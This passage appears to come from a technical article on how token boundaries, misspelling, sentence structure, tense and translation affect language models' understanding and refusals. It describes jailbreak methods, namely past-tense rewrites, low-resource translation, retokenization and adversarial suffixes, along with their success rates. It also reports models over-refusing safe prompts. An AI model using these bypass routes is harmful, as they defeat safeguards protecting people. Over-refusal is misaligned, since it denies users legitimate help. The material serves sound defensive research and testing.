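chunkability = 1 − (number of tokens) / (number of characters)

The toy vocabulary splits "hugs" into [hug, s], which gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Splitting it into single letters gives 0. The measure is then correlated with how quickly and accurately people judged 28,730 English words. If a tokenizer is humanlike in this sense, people should recognise the words it keeps whole more quickly and accurately.

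By this standard, the Unigram algorithm was less humanlike than BPE and WordPiece in earlier work that the paper cites. Yet Schulz and colleagues found that classifiers with Unigram tokenizers withstood the word alterations that misled classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers. A developer who wants a robust tokenizer should therefore test its robustness directly rather than infer it from similarity to human reading.

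### Sentences that people misread

People also misread sentences in which every word is familiar and correctly spelled. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers take "the deer" to be what the man hunted until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its beginning leads readers to a wrong interpretation.

Frazier and Rayner (1982) tracked people's eyes as they read sentences of this kind. They slowed down at the words that ruled out the first interpretation, and often looked back to the ambiguous part. This suggested that readers noticed the error and tried to correct it.

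Readers often correct a misreading only partly. Christianson and colleagues (2001) questioned people about sentences they had just read, and found that many kept the first interpretation alongside the new one. After reading "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", they understood that the dog had barked but still believed that the boy had washed it. In a later experiment, people who paraphrased such sentences made the same mistake.

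Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002) proposed a more general account, which they called good-enough processing. In their view, people often settle for an interpretation that serves the task at hand, even if it doesn't fully match the grammar of the sentence. A well-known example is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Most people take it to mean that every head injury needs attention, and they usually don't notice that it literally means any head injury can be ignored, however trivial.

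### The same sentences given to models

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave people and models the same questions about garden-path sentences. People saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, and then had five seconds to answer. Each person read only one test sentence, so nobody could learn from earlier ones how to avoid the misreading. People answered 95.4% of simple questions correctly, such as whether the deer had run into the woods, but only 37.0% correctly when asked whether the man had hunted the deer.

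Not all of these errors came from misreading the grammar. The researchers also reordered the sentence to "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no garden path. Accuracy improved, but for plausible events the improvement was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.065). Replacing "the deer" with "the child", which a man is unlikely to hunt, improved accuracy more. The experiment counted only "no" as a correct answer to the question about the deer, but the strictly correct answer is "not necessarily". Someone who answered "yes" may have understood the grammar and reasonably inferred that the man was hunting the deer.

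Much like people, models did better on reordered sentences and on implausible events. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged only 78%. Within each family, larger models were more similar to people in which items they found hard. The researchers also asked models to split each sentence into two simple ones, which depends less on judging what probably happened. Almost all models managed this more than 90% of the time with the reordered sentences but less often with the garden paths, so the grammar caused some of the difficulty.

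A second study by the same team, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), tested seven kinds of difficult sentence on people and 31 models. The first four rows of the table show garden-path sentences. GPT-5 used its low reasoning setting.

| Kind of sentence | People | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or subject ("hunted the deer ran") | 13.3% | 36% | 12% | 32% |
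| Noun or verb ("the complex houses married soldiers") | 18.5% | 65% | 22% | 45% |
| Object or clause ("saw the lights were off") | 29.7% | 39% | 10% | 45% |
| Shortened relative clause ("the chef hired last month worked") | 41.7% | 40% | 34% | 65% |
| Multiple negation ("no head injury is too trivial") | 28.0% | 51% | 79% | 83% |
| Clauses nested two deep | 32.3% | 52% | 79% | 98% |
| Two similar nouns ("the banker that the barber praised") | 36.9% | 52% | 91% | 100% |

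Guessing would give about 50% on a yes-or-no question, so scores far below 50% mean that people and models consistently chose the wrong interpretation. The smaller Qwen model scored higher than the larger one on most of the garden paths, but its scores there average 45%, close to guessing. The larger model averages 19.5%, which suggests that it understood enough of the sentence to be misled by it, as people were. On the other three kinds of sentence, the larger model was clearly better.

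Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested clauses and similar nouns mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while a garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation. They say this still needs testing. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 29 to 55 points on each kind of garden path, to an average of about 88%, but several smaller models got worse when they reasoned.

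The absolute scores of people and models are not directly comparable, because people could not look back at earlier words and a slow answer counted as wrong, while the models received the whole sentence and worked examples. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports another experiment on nested sentences, in which people's accuracy fell from 83% to 39% over three levels of complexity and then rose to 72% at the fourth, while models got steadily worse. The paper suggests that people may switch to a more careful strategy when a sentence is hard enough.

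For testers, these experiments mainly show that a model can misunderstand a text whose words are all intact. The sentences use common words with normal spelling and canonical tokens, and people misunderstand them too. If a model misreads an ambiguous request of this kind, repairing the tokens is unlikely to help.

### Comparing surprisal with reading times

Many comparisons of people and models use a less direct measure called surprisal. It expresses how unexpected a word is in its context, according to a language model:

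surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. People generally take longer to read words with higher surprisal, so researchers often treat a close fit between surprisal and reading time as evidence that a model predicts language much as people do. Tokenization complicates the comparison, because reading experiments measure time per word while the model gives probabilities per token.

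The usual solution is to add up the surprisals of a word's tokens. GPT-2 splits "decomposition" into [dec, om, position]. If these tokens had probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, the word's surprisal would be 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 bits. Linguists would divide the word differently, into "de", "compos(e)" and "(i)tion".

In *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes*, Nair and Resnik (2023) tested whether this difference matters. They trained three simple statistical models on the same English text, divided into whole words, BPE tokens or meaningful parts of words. Then they used the surprisal from each model to predict reading times from two experiments, one with 10 readers and one with 181. Overall, the three models predicted reading times about equally well.

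This average mostly reflects whole words, because the BPE tokenizer split only 5% of the words. For those split words, the BPE model's predictions were significantly worse than for whole words, while the model based on meaningful parts showed no such drop. Surprisal should also rise gradually as a word gets more parts, but with BPE it jumped between one token and two, then stayed about the same for three and four. The study covered only English and did not use neural networks, so the result may differ for current models. Still, anyone studying fragmented words should check the fit for those words separately.

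A further complication comes from the space that most tokenizers attach to the start of a word. As Oh and Schuler showed in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024), this can make the probabilities of all possible next words add up to more than 1. Suppose that a model gives [_pug] a probability of 0.6 and [_bun] a probability of 0.4, and that [_pug] is followed half the time by [s] and half the time by a new word. Multiplying the token probabilities gives:

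- "pug": 0.6
- "pugs": 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- "bun": 0.4

The total is 1.3 because the 0.6 for "pug" includes the cases where the word is "pugs". Counting "pug" as complete only if the next token begins with a space lowers its probability to 0.3 and brings the total to 1. This also raises the surprisal of "pug" from 0.74 to 1.74 bits. Without the correction, that extra bit would be added to the following word's surprisal, which could make the wrong word look difficult.

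Pimentel and Meister (2024) also argued that leaving out the space after a word is incorrect. Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, disagree that there is a single right way to treat spaces. Researchers in traditional eye-tracking studies usually count the space before a word as part of it, while some newer datasets divide each space equally between the words on either side. The choice should depend on how the researchers collected their data, not on the tokenizer.

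They solve this by converting the token model into a character model. The program adds up the probabilities of the token sequences that spell a given string, as in the total P(x) from the retokenization tests. There are usually too many sequences to add up exactly, so it approximates the total. The researcher can then calculate the surprisal of any stretch of characters, whether or not it matches a token.

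Giulianelli and colleagues tried this on four sets of eye-tracking data and found that the surprisal of the whole word was rarely the best predictor. In one dataset, the surprisal of a word's first three characters was a better predictor of whether readers would skip it. This makes sense because people can see the start of the next word before their eyes reach it. A comparison limited to whole tokens could have missed the effect.

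Models can also avoid tokens altogether by processing text as an image. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) found such models useful for predicting human reading across languages, particularly in non-Latin scripts.

Better handling of tokens doesn't remove every difference between surprisal and reading times. For one kind of garden-path sentence, GPT-2's surprisal at the critical words was about 4 bits higher than in an unambiguous version, which correctly predicted that people would slow down but greatly underestimated how much. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) found that surprisal alone could not account for the size of the slowdown in any of the models tested. People may be doing something at these words that next-word probability doesn't capture, such as revising their first interpretation.

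### Where the analogy breaks down

Most of the human experiments measured speed or comprehension, while the tests of refusal measured whether a model refused. A drop in reading speed and a rise in unsafe answers are not on a common scale, so these results can't show whether people or models are more sensitive to unusual text.

People also cope partly by slowing down. A reader who stumbles over "rpoblem" can look at it longer or go back to it. A model without a reasoning stage does a fixed amount of processing for each token and then has to begin its reply. Reasoning gives a model something closer to a second look, which helped GPT-5 with garden-path sentences, but it doesn't reliably help with damaged text. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, keyboard errors reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

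The largest gap in the analogy concerns refusal. People have no separate stage of training in which they learn to decline requests written in one particular format. Once readers have worked out that "haet" means "hate", they will probably make the same decision as they would with the correct spelling. Mismatched generalization implies that a model can understand a request and still fail to refuse it, which has no counterpart in the reading experiments.

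Still, people do not always respond to the full meaning of a request. The garden-path experiments show that they can answer confidently even when they have misread a sentence. A person who skims a badly misspelled message might miss the one word that makes it objectionable and agree to help.

No published study appears to have given people and models the same altered requests and compared their decisions. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) recommends that safety evaluations of models distinguish between handling an altered request safely and failing to understand it. A study that included people would need the same distinction. It could show both groups three versions of each request (one spelled normally, one with safety-related words misspelled, and one with neutral words misspelled) and ask what the request means and whether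 an assistant should help with it.

If people and models both misunderstood the same altered requests, the explanation would be that the alteration made them hard to read. If both understood the requests but only the models changed their decisions, the cause would have to be specific to models. Retokenized requests could then help show whether that cause is fragmentation. This test would work only on models, because a retokenized request looks the same as the original to a human reader.

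## Deciding whether tokenization or the composition of meaning is at fault

Models sometimes respond wrongly to requests in which every word is spelled correctly and tokenized as usual. Fragmentation can't explain these failures. A more likely cause is an error in composing meaning, which is how a model combines word meanings and sentence structure to interpret the whole request. Garden-path sentences showed that models can get this step wrong on harmless text. Similar errors can make a model answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

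### Requests moved into the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about what people did in the past. They tried 20 rewrites of each request and recorded a success if any rewrite produced an unsafe reply. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table shows the success rates, as judged by GPT-4.

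| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Allowing 20 attempts per request inflates these rates, but GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 57% of the requests after a single rewrite. The rates also depend on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's rate after 20 attempts was 65% instead of 88%.

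A request rewritten in another tense has different tokens from the original, but they are the canonical tokens of common words. Rewriting requests in the future tense provides a rough control for the effect of rewriting in general. This also weakened refusal, but in every model the effect was smaller than with the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. They did not test which explanation is right.

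Questions about history are often innocent, so a model fails only when its answer gives instructions that someone could use today. When the researchers tested OpenAI's first reasoning models later in 2024, the attack had a success rate of 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview. Summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned that a request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because it referred to the past. Their answers tended to be less specific than those of the other models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

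A fine-tuning experiment showed that missing training examples could account for the failure. Without changing the tokenizer, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up a small proportion of the training data, and to zero when they made up a larger proportion. However, refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6% in the first case and to 22% in the second.

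### Harmless requests with an alarming word

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures the opposite error, over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, one of which uses words that also have an unsafe meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made through small edits to the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. A model that judges the whole request should answer the first and refuse the second.

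Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on prompts that placed a violent word in a safe context, such as a video game, fully refusing 24 of 25. In most cases it recognised the safe context but refused anyway. When a prompt used a violent word figuratively, it often refused the literal request and then answered the intended question. It evidently interpreted the figure of speech correctly, but the violent word still affected its reply.

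Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting, meaning that the models are too sensitive to certain words or phrases. It doesn't explain every refusal. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts, and most of those asked for private details about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. The kind of information requested seems to have triggered these refusals, and the model failed to consider that the person does not exist.

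The tokens of the user's message can't fully explain the refusals either. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the same safe prompts with its original system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, and 14% without it. Adding a safety instruction to a Mistral model raised its full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. The user's text was identical in each comparison, so the difference came from how the model responded to it.

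The past-tense results also suggest that refusal depends heavily on individual words. Rewriting requests in the past tense was less effective for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that these requests contain conspicuous words that are enough to trigger a refusal. If so, a model that is poor at combining the meanings of words could also be more vulnerable to fragmentation. When its refusal depends on one alarming word, splitting that word removes the main cue, while a model that used the meaning of the whole request might still refuse. This would explain why Li and colleagues found that altering safety-related words caused the disruption.

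### Translation as a mixed case

Translation changes a prompt's words, grammar, tokens and often its script, so any of these could cause a failure after translation. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported the best-known early result. Translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised the rate at which they bypassed a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts.

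That study tested GPT-4, and some later results are much lower. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts and 35 to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3%).

The widest recent test, Migone's *Global Security Blind Spots* (2026), covers ten models and 79 languages. Migone considered only requests that a model had handled safely in English and measured how often the translated version got an unsafe answer. The average ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The language families with the highest risk were broadly the same across models, but degenerate translations may partly account for that pattern. The rates also don't support a ranking of the models, because nine of the ten changed places when Migone used other methods to select requests with safe English answers, even though the models' replies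 were the same.

Some models are less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, with ten replies to each prompt. English had the highest rate of unsafe replies in 22 configurations. The researchers ran each model with several sampling settings, so these 22 configurations represent fewer than 22 models. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones. Grok's average rate of unsafe replies was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

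Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali because it did not understand the prompts, and found incomprehension in only 2.2% of its safe replies. On a second set of prompts, the same number of the 53 configurations were least safe in English, though fewer of them were Grok and some were GPT models. The researchers have no explanation for the mechanism.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fragmentation alone determines multilingual safety. Tokenizers usually split English less than languages such as Bengali or Swahili, so if that idea were true, English should be the safest. Fragmentation could still contribute, with a larger opposing effect hiding its influence.

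Comparing languages can't show how much tokenization contributes to safety failures, because languages that tokenizers split heavily also tend to have less pretraining text and fewer safety examples. Machine translation and automatic judges are also often less reliable in these languages. The script may have a separate effect, since *Minionese* reports that a model's vulnerability to transliterated prompts, which spell one language in another's script, depends on the script.

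Zhang and colleagues tried to separate several causes with a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. For prompt i, model j and language l, it estimates the probability of a safe reply as

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The parameter θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The parameter β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

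None of these terms isolates tokenization. If every tokenizer split Swahili heavily, the effect would appear in γ. If only one company's tokenizer did, the effect would appear in that company's δ, and if a key word in one prompt broke into unusual fragments, the effect would appear in τ. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe errors mattered, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car". But even an accurate translation can be heavily fragmented, so tokenization could still affect τ.

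A better test keeps the language fixed and changes only the token boundaries. Ghosh and Jyothi used this test to measure accuracy and found larger losses in languages whose words are split into more tokens, but nobody appears to have used it to measure refusal across many languages. Testers could also retokenize English requests until they have as many tokens per word as the Swahili translations. If the model still refused the English requests, the number of tokens alone probably would not explain a failure to refuse the Swahili ones.

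The test should count refusals, unsafe answers and irrelevant answers separately. *TukaBench* (2026) found that prompts in African languages mainly increased replies that were neither refusals nor harmful answers. A low rate of unsafe replies in these languages may therefore reflect the model's poor understanding of the prompt. It may also reflect poor translation, since *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found higher rates of unsafe replies in isiXhosa and isiZulu when people translated the prompts.

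Outside English, one model can also refuse too few harmful requests while another refuses too many safe ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two open models in English and 11 other languages. One refused 94.0% of harmful requests in English but only 74.0% in Turkish. The other refused unsafe prompts about as often in every language, but its refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% elsewhere. An average of the two measures can hide this difference. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones in one score, but a tester needs the two rates separately to diagnose a failure.

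### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Besides tokenization and composition, a third possibility is that the model represents the request as harmful and still does not refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for this from comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token before the reply.

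They sorted instructions into four groups, according to whether each was harmful and whether the model refused it. The informative groups were the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for these two groups clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered lay close to the harmful ones it refused. At the last template token, they clustered by whether the model refused, so the same request lay close to the harmless ones that the model answered.

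Another possible explanation for the grouping at the template token is that the model had changed its assessment of the harm by then. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2 the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two directions.

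The researchers therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful instruction, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly", which was correct, to "No". The harmfulness direction thus changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction made it produce refusal words even when they were the wrong answer.

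This separation provides another explanation for the XSTest results. A model may correctly identify a request as harmless and still refuse it, in which case understanding the sentence better would not help. Zhao and colleagues also found that some attacks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) extends the idea to translation by examining a multilingual model on English and several Indian languages. The model's middle layers detected harm using a representation shared across the languages, although the signal was stronger in English. Its later layers produced the refusal along a direction nearly perpendicular to that signal. A model can therefore detect harm in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

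A diagnosis should therefore identify both which change in the input causes the failure and which stage of processing fails. Unusual token boundaries could prevent the model from recovering a word, combining the words correctly, or refusing a request it recognises as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' experiments did not include retokenized requests, and nobody has yet shown which of these stages fails most often when the token boundaries change.

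### Five tests

Each test in the table compares two versions of the same request and finds a fault if the model refuses one but gives an unsafe answer to the other.

| Test | What it changes | What it holds fixed | What a fault implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bytes recut | Token boundaries | Text and template | Refusal depends on the boundaries |
| Altered spelling | Letters, and usually tokens | Intended meaning and template | Refusal depends on the spelling, the fragments or both |
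| Suspect token replaced | One token, replaced by normal tokens that spell the same string | Text and template | If the replacement restores refusal, the token is probably defective |
| Template corrected | Tokens around the message | The message and its tokens | The template causes the unsafe answer |
| Meaning rephrased | Wording and grammar | The underlying request, with canonical tokens and correct spelling | Refusal depends on how the request is worded |

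The template test should come first, because a faulty template can distort every later comparison, as it did at first for Wolf and colleagues.

Recutting the text and replacing a suspect token are both forms of retokenization, but they usually reveal a fault through opposite changes in refusal. Splitting normal tokens makes refusal less reliable, while splitting a glitch token makes it more reliable.

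Rephrasing is the hardest test to interpret because a new wording can change what the request means, so testers should check that the original and the rephrased request both call for a refusal. They should also try several kinds of rephrasing, since on some models, rephrasing a request in the future tense had much less effect than rephrasing it in the past tense.

### A worked case

In an invented example, a developer tests a chat model on 200 harmful requests. People check the model's single reply to each request and find 31 unsafe replies. The developer then inspects the token IDs of the complete prompt and finds a stray space at the end of the template. Deleting the space reduces the number of unsafe replies to 4, so the template accounts for 27 of the 31 failures. Replacing a suspected glitch token in the remaining four requests makes no difference.

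Next, the developer misspells the safety-related words, and the number of unsafe answers rises from 4 to 26. The developer then restores the correct spelling but splits those words into as many tokens as the misspelled versions had. This produces 24 unsafe answers, 23 of them to requests that had also failed when misspelled. Fragmentation is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the misspellings' effect.

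The developer then rewrites all 200 requests in the past tense and tests both wordings with both kinds of tokenization. The table shows the number of unsafe answers out of 200.

| | Canonical | Retokenized |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4 | 24 |
| Past tense | 34 | 94 |

Retokenization alone adds 20 unsafe answers to the baseline of 4, and the past tense alone adds 30. If the effects were additive, the two changes together would produce 54 unsafe answers, but they produce 94. The extra 40 come from an interaction, in which each change makes the other more damaging.

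The results for individual requests show that the 40 are those that fail only when both changes are present. Of the other requests, 4 fail in every version, 20 fail whenever they are retokenized, 30 fail whenever they are in the past tense, and 106 never fail. In a real test, some requests would also fail in the original version and succeed in an altered one, so a tester should count changes in both directions.

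The developer also runs 200 matching harmless requests through the same four versions. The model refuses between 10 and 14 of them each time, and its answers stay on topic, so general confusion is unlikely to have caused the unsafe answers.

The model gives 94 unsafe answers when both changes are present, 90 more than when neither is. Restoring the canonical tokens would prevent 60 of those 90, leaving 34 unsafe answers in total. Making the model respond to the past tense as it does to the original wording would prevent 70, leaving 24. The 60 and 70 add up to more than 90 because both include the 40 failures that need both changes. Tokenization therefore accounts for 22% of the 90 if the developer counts only the 20 requests that fail from retokenization alone, and 67% if the developer counts all 60 failures that canonical tokens would prevent.

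A harmfulness probe at the last token of the instruction can narrow down where the failure occurs. Suppose it still classifies 30 of those 40 requests as harmful in the version with both changes. For these, the model probably detected the harm but failed to refuse. For the other 10, the model may have lost the information earlier, or it may represent the harm in a direction that the probe doesn't measure.

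The diagnosis is a faulty template, which has been repaired, and two remaining weaknesses that reinforce each other. A developer who tested only one change at a time would have expected the combination to produce 54 unsafe answers, 40 fewer than it did.

### The dispute over the root cause

Aswal and Jaiswal call tokenization the root cause of the failures they found with phonetic spelling. Unusual tokens may instead only expose safety training that is too narrow. The past-tense results support this explanation, because they show the same mismatched generalization with ordinary tokens.

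Wolf and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Using only harmless prompts, they trained a copy of OLMo-2-7B to respond to retokenized prompts as it did to the canonical ones. The training also moved the final-layer activations for retokenized harmful prompts about three quarters of the way towards their canonical values, but the attack's success rate fell only from 40.0% to 31.5%. On harmful requests with eight random characters replaced, the share of unsafe replies rose from 19.5% before the training to 26.5% after it. Training the model to handle unusual tokens therefore did little to improve refusal when the training included no harmful prompts.

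Wolf and colleagues also proved that retokenizing a prompt does not change the best possible prediction of the reply, because the text contains the same information however it is split. The task therefore doesn't require a model to behave differently on unusual tokens, so broader training could in principle remove the difference.

But the tokenizer determines which inputs fall outside the safety training. The toy vocabulary allows three tokenizations of "hugs", and training on canonical text covers only one, leaving the model's behaviour on the other two unspecified. If the vocabulary contained only single bytes, each text would have exactly one tokenization, so the same safety data would leave no such gap. The tokenizer also affects how far a typo moves the input from the training data. Spelling and grammar errors harmed the byte-level model less than average in tests by Altıntaş and colleagues,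 though these tests did not cover refusal.

For retokenized requests, both sides are partly right. The failure occurs only when the tokenizer allows several token sequences for the same text and safety training covers only one of them, so changing either could prevent it. For misspelled requests, it is still unclear how much of the failure is due to tokenization. The objection to blaming tokenization is strongest for requests in the past tense. A model with a different tokenizer would still have too few examples of refusing them, so tokenization cannot be the root cause of failed refusals in general.

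## Repairing the weakness and checking the repair

Glitch tokens and faulty templates each have their own repairs, which don't change the model. If refusal depends on token boundaries or spelling, a developer can either clean up the input or train the model further. Cleaning up the input takes less work, but anyone who runs an open model can skip that step.

### Encoding all text on the server

A provider that accepts only text, or decodes incoming tokens and encodes them again, almost always gives the model canonical tokens. On the requests that Wolf and colleagues tested, this would have reduced OLMo-2-7B's unsafe rate from 40.0% to zero without any training. This defense doesn't help against misspelled requests, because their unusual fragments are already the canonical tokens of the misspelled text.

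Re-encoding also changes the record of what a model did. The LessWrong post *Weird re-tokenization symmetries and compression research* describes a small model that writes the sum 521 one digit at a time, as three tokens. If a program stores the answer as text and encodes it again, 521 becomes a single token, and the model appears to have done the addition in one step. A provider that investigates failures should therefore store the original token IDs along with the text.

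### Cleaning up or screening misspelled prompts

A server can also normalize the spelling before it tokenizes a message. The simplest form is Unicode normalization, which gives one encoding to a character that can be stored in several ways, such as an "é" stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Fixing typos requires a spelling corrector, and its mistakes become part of the prompt. It may alter a username, a line of code or a phonetic spelling that is normal for the writer.

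One way to limit this damage is for the server to run the model on both the original message and the corrected copy. It would refuse if either run led to a refusal, and otherwise return the answer to the original. This roughly doubles the computation, and it adds a wrong refusal whenever the corrector turns a harmless word into an alarming one.

No published test appears to show how much refusal a spelling corrector restores. Zhu and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by putting back the original tokens, but a real corrector has to infer the intended words. Aswal and Jaiswal also report that phonetic spellings can get past standard defences.

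A server can instead use a second model to check whether a prompt is dangerous. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that this blocked over 99.5% of dangerous prompts with random capitals, scrambled letters and similar noise. With Llama-3-8B as the second model, the check was slightly less effective on dangerous prompts without noise, because scrambling made a prompt easier to recognise as suspicious. The check could therefore also block harmless messages that contain typos, which are common in ordinary use, and the developer needs to know how often this happens.

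In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the prompt's embeddings instead of its text. Their program generates a reply, has a moderation service score its harmfulness, and changes the embeddings slightly to lower the score. This removed nearly all flagged replies from five models, usually within two rounds. However, each round requires several new replies. The tests covered direct requests and adversarial wording, but not unusual token boundaries.

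### Random retokenization at run time

An early defence retokenized every prompt. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested it against adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a request to prevent a refusal. The idea was that a suffix depends on a particular combination of tokens, so breaking those tokens might disable it.

The defence used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges. In the toy vocabulary, "hug" needs two merges, u + g and then h + ug. If the program skips each merge with a probability of 0.4, the results are:

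- [hug]: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%
- [h, ug]: 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%
- [h, u, g]: 40%, because without "ug" the later merge is impossible

According to lecture slides from Northeastern University, a skip rate of 0.4 worked best for some models. Retokenization made the attacks less successful, but it could also raise the rate of unsafe answers to requests with no suffix.

Later tests of random retokenization on OLMo-2-7B explain this side effect. A server that retokenizes every prompt can weaken the model's refusal of plain requests while protecting it from adversarial suffixes. The defence makes sense only for a model already trained to refuse reliably under unusual token boundaries.

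### Training on varied segmentations

*LiteToken* (2026) notes that the fixed splits of standard BPE limit a model's robustness to noisy input. Machine translation researchers had already tried varying the splits during training. In 2018, Taku Kudo introduced subword regularization, which samples from several possible segmentations of each sentence, and BPE-dropout later did the same for BPE tokenizers.

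*StochasTok* (2025) introduced a method that works with any tokenizer. It starts from the canonical tokens, picks one at random, replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same string, and repeats. A developer can use it during pretraining and then switch it off, or apply it to a pretrained model.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that splitting tokens in two leaves out some tokenizations. Suppose a vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution", but neither "revol" nor "volution". StochasTok can't reach [re, vol, ution], because the first split would have to produce one of the two missing tokens. It also produces some of the reachable tokenizations more often than others. The researchers therefore built Uniform-K, a sampler that is equally likely to pick any tokenization at a chosen distance from the canonical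 one.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on multiple-choice word puzzles, such as which word contains the most of a given letter. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of puzzles correctly with canonical tokens. Its accuracy was 29.8 points lower with random tokenizations, and only 6.1% after a search for damaging ones. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, it answered 69.6% correctly under the search, and its canonical accuracy was about the same as before.

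Another version of the repair needs no training. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples with unusual tokenizations before each question. Its accuracy on randomly retokenized puzzles was 81.7%, compared with 70.3% when the examples were tokenized canonically. The gains on six general benchmarks ranged from 0.8 to 4.7 points.

Steger and colleagues recommend varied segmentation for fine-tuning in general. Ghosh and Jyothi also found that training with it made models more robust, even in other languages when all the training data were in English. Both studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the training protects refusal.

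Wolf and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Fine-tuning on canonically tokenized prompts raised the search's success rate from 40.0% to 50.0%. The rate was 41.0% after fine-tuning on prompts retokenized to 1.3 times their original length, and 33.0% at 3.1 times. Varying the segmentation mostly prevented the harm from ordinary fine-tuning but repaired little of the original weakness.

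### Retokenizing the prompt but not the reply

StochasTok retokenizes all of the training text, including the part that the model has to predict. Wolf and colleagues proved that this raises the lowest loss a model can reach. Let q(t | x) be the probability that the training program splits text x into the token sequence t. Then, averaged over the training data,

token loss = text loss + H(q) + KL(q ‖ P)

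The text loss measures how well the model predicts the text, regardless of how it is split. H(q), the entropy of the splits, measures how unpredictable they are. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the splits are from q. This term is zero when they match, but H(q) remains.

For example, if the program picks one of the three toy tokenizations of "hugs" uniformly at random, H(q) is log 3, or about 1.10 nats. Even a model that predicts "hugs" with certainty can't predict which of the three splits will come, so its average loss on the word can't fall below 1.10 nats.

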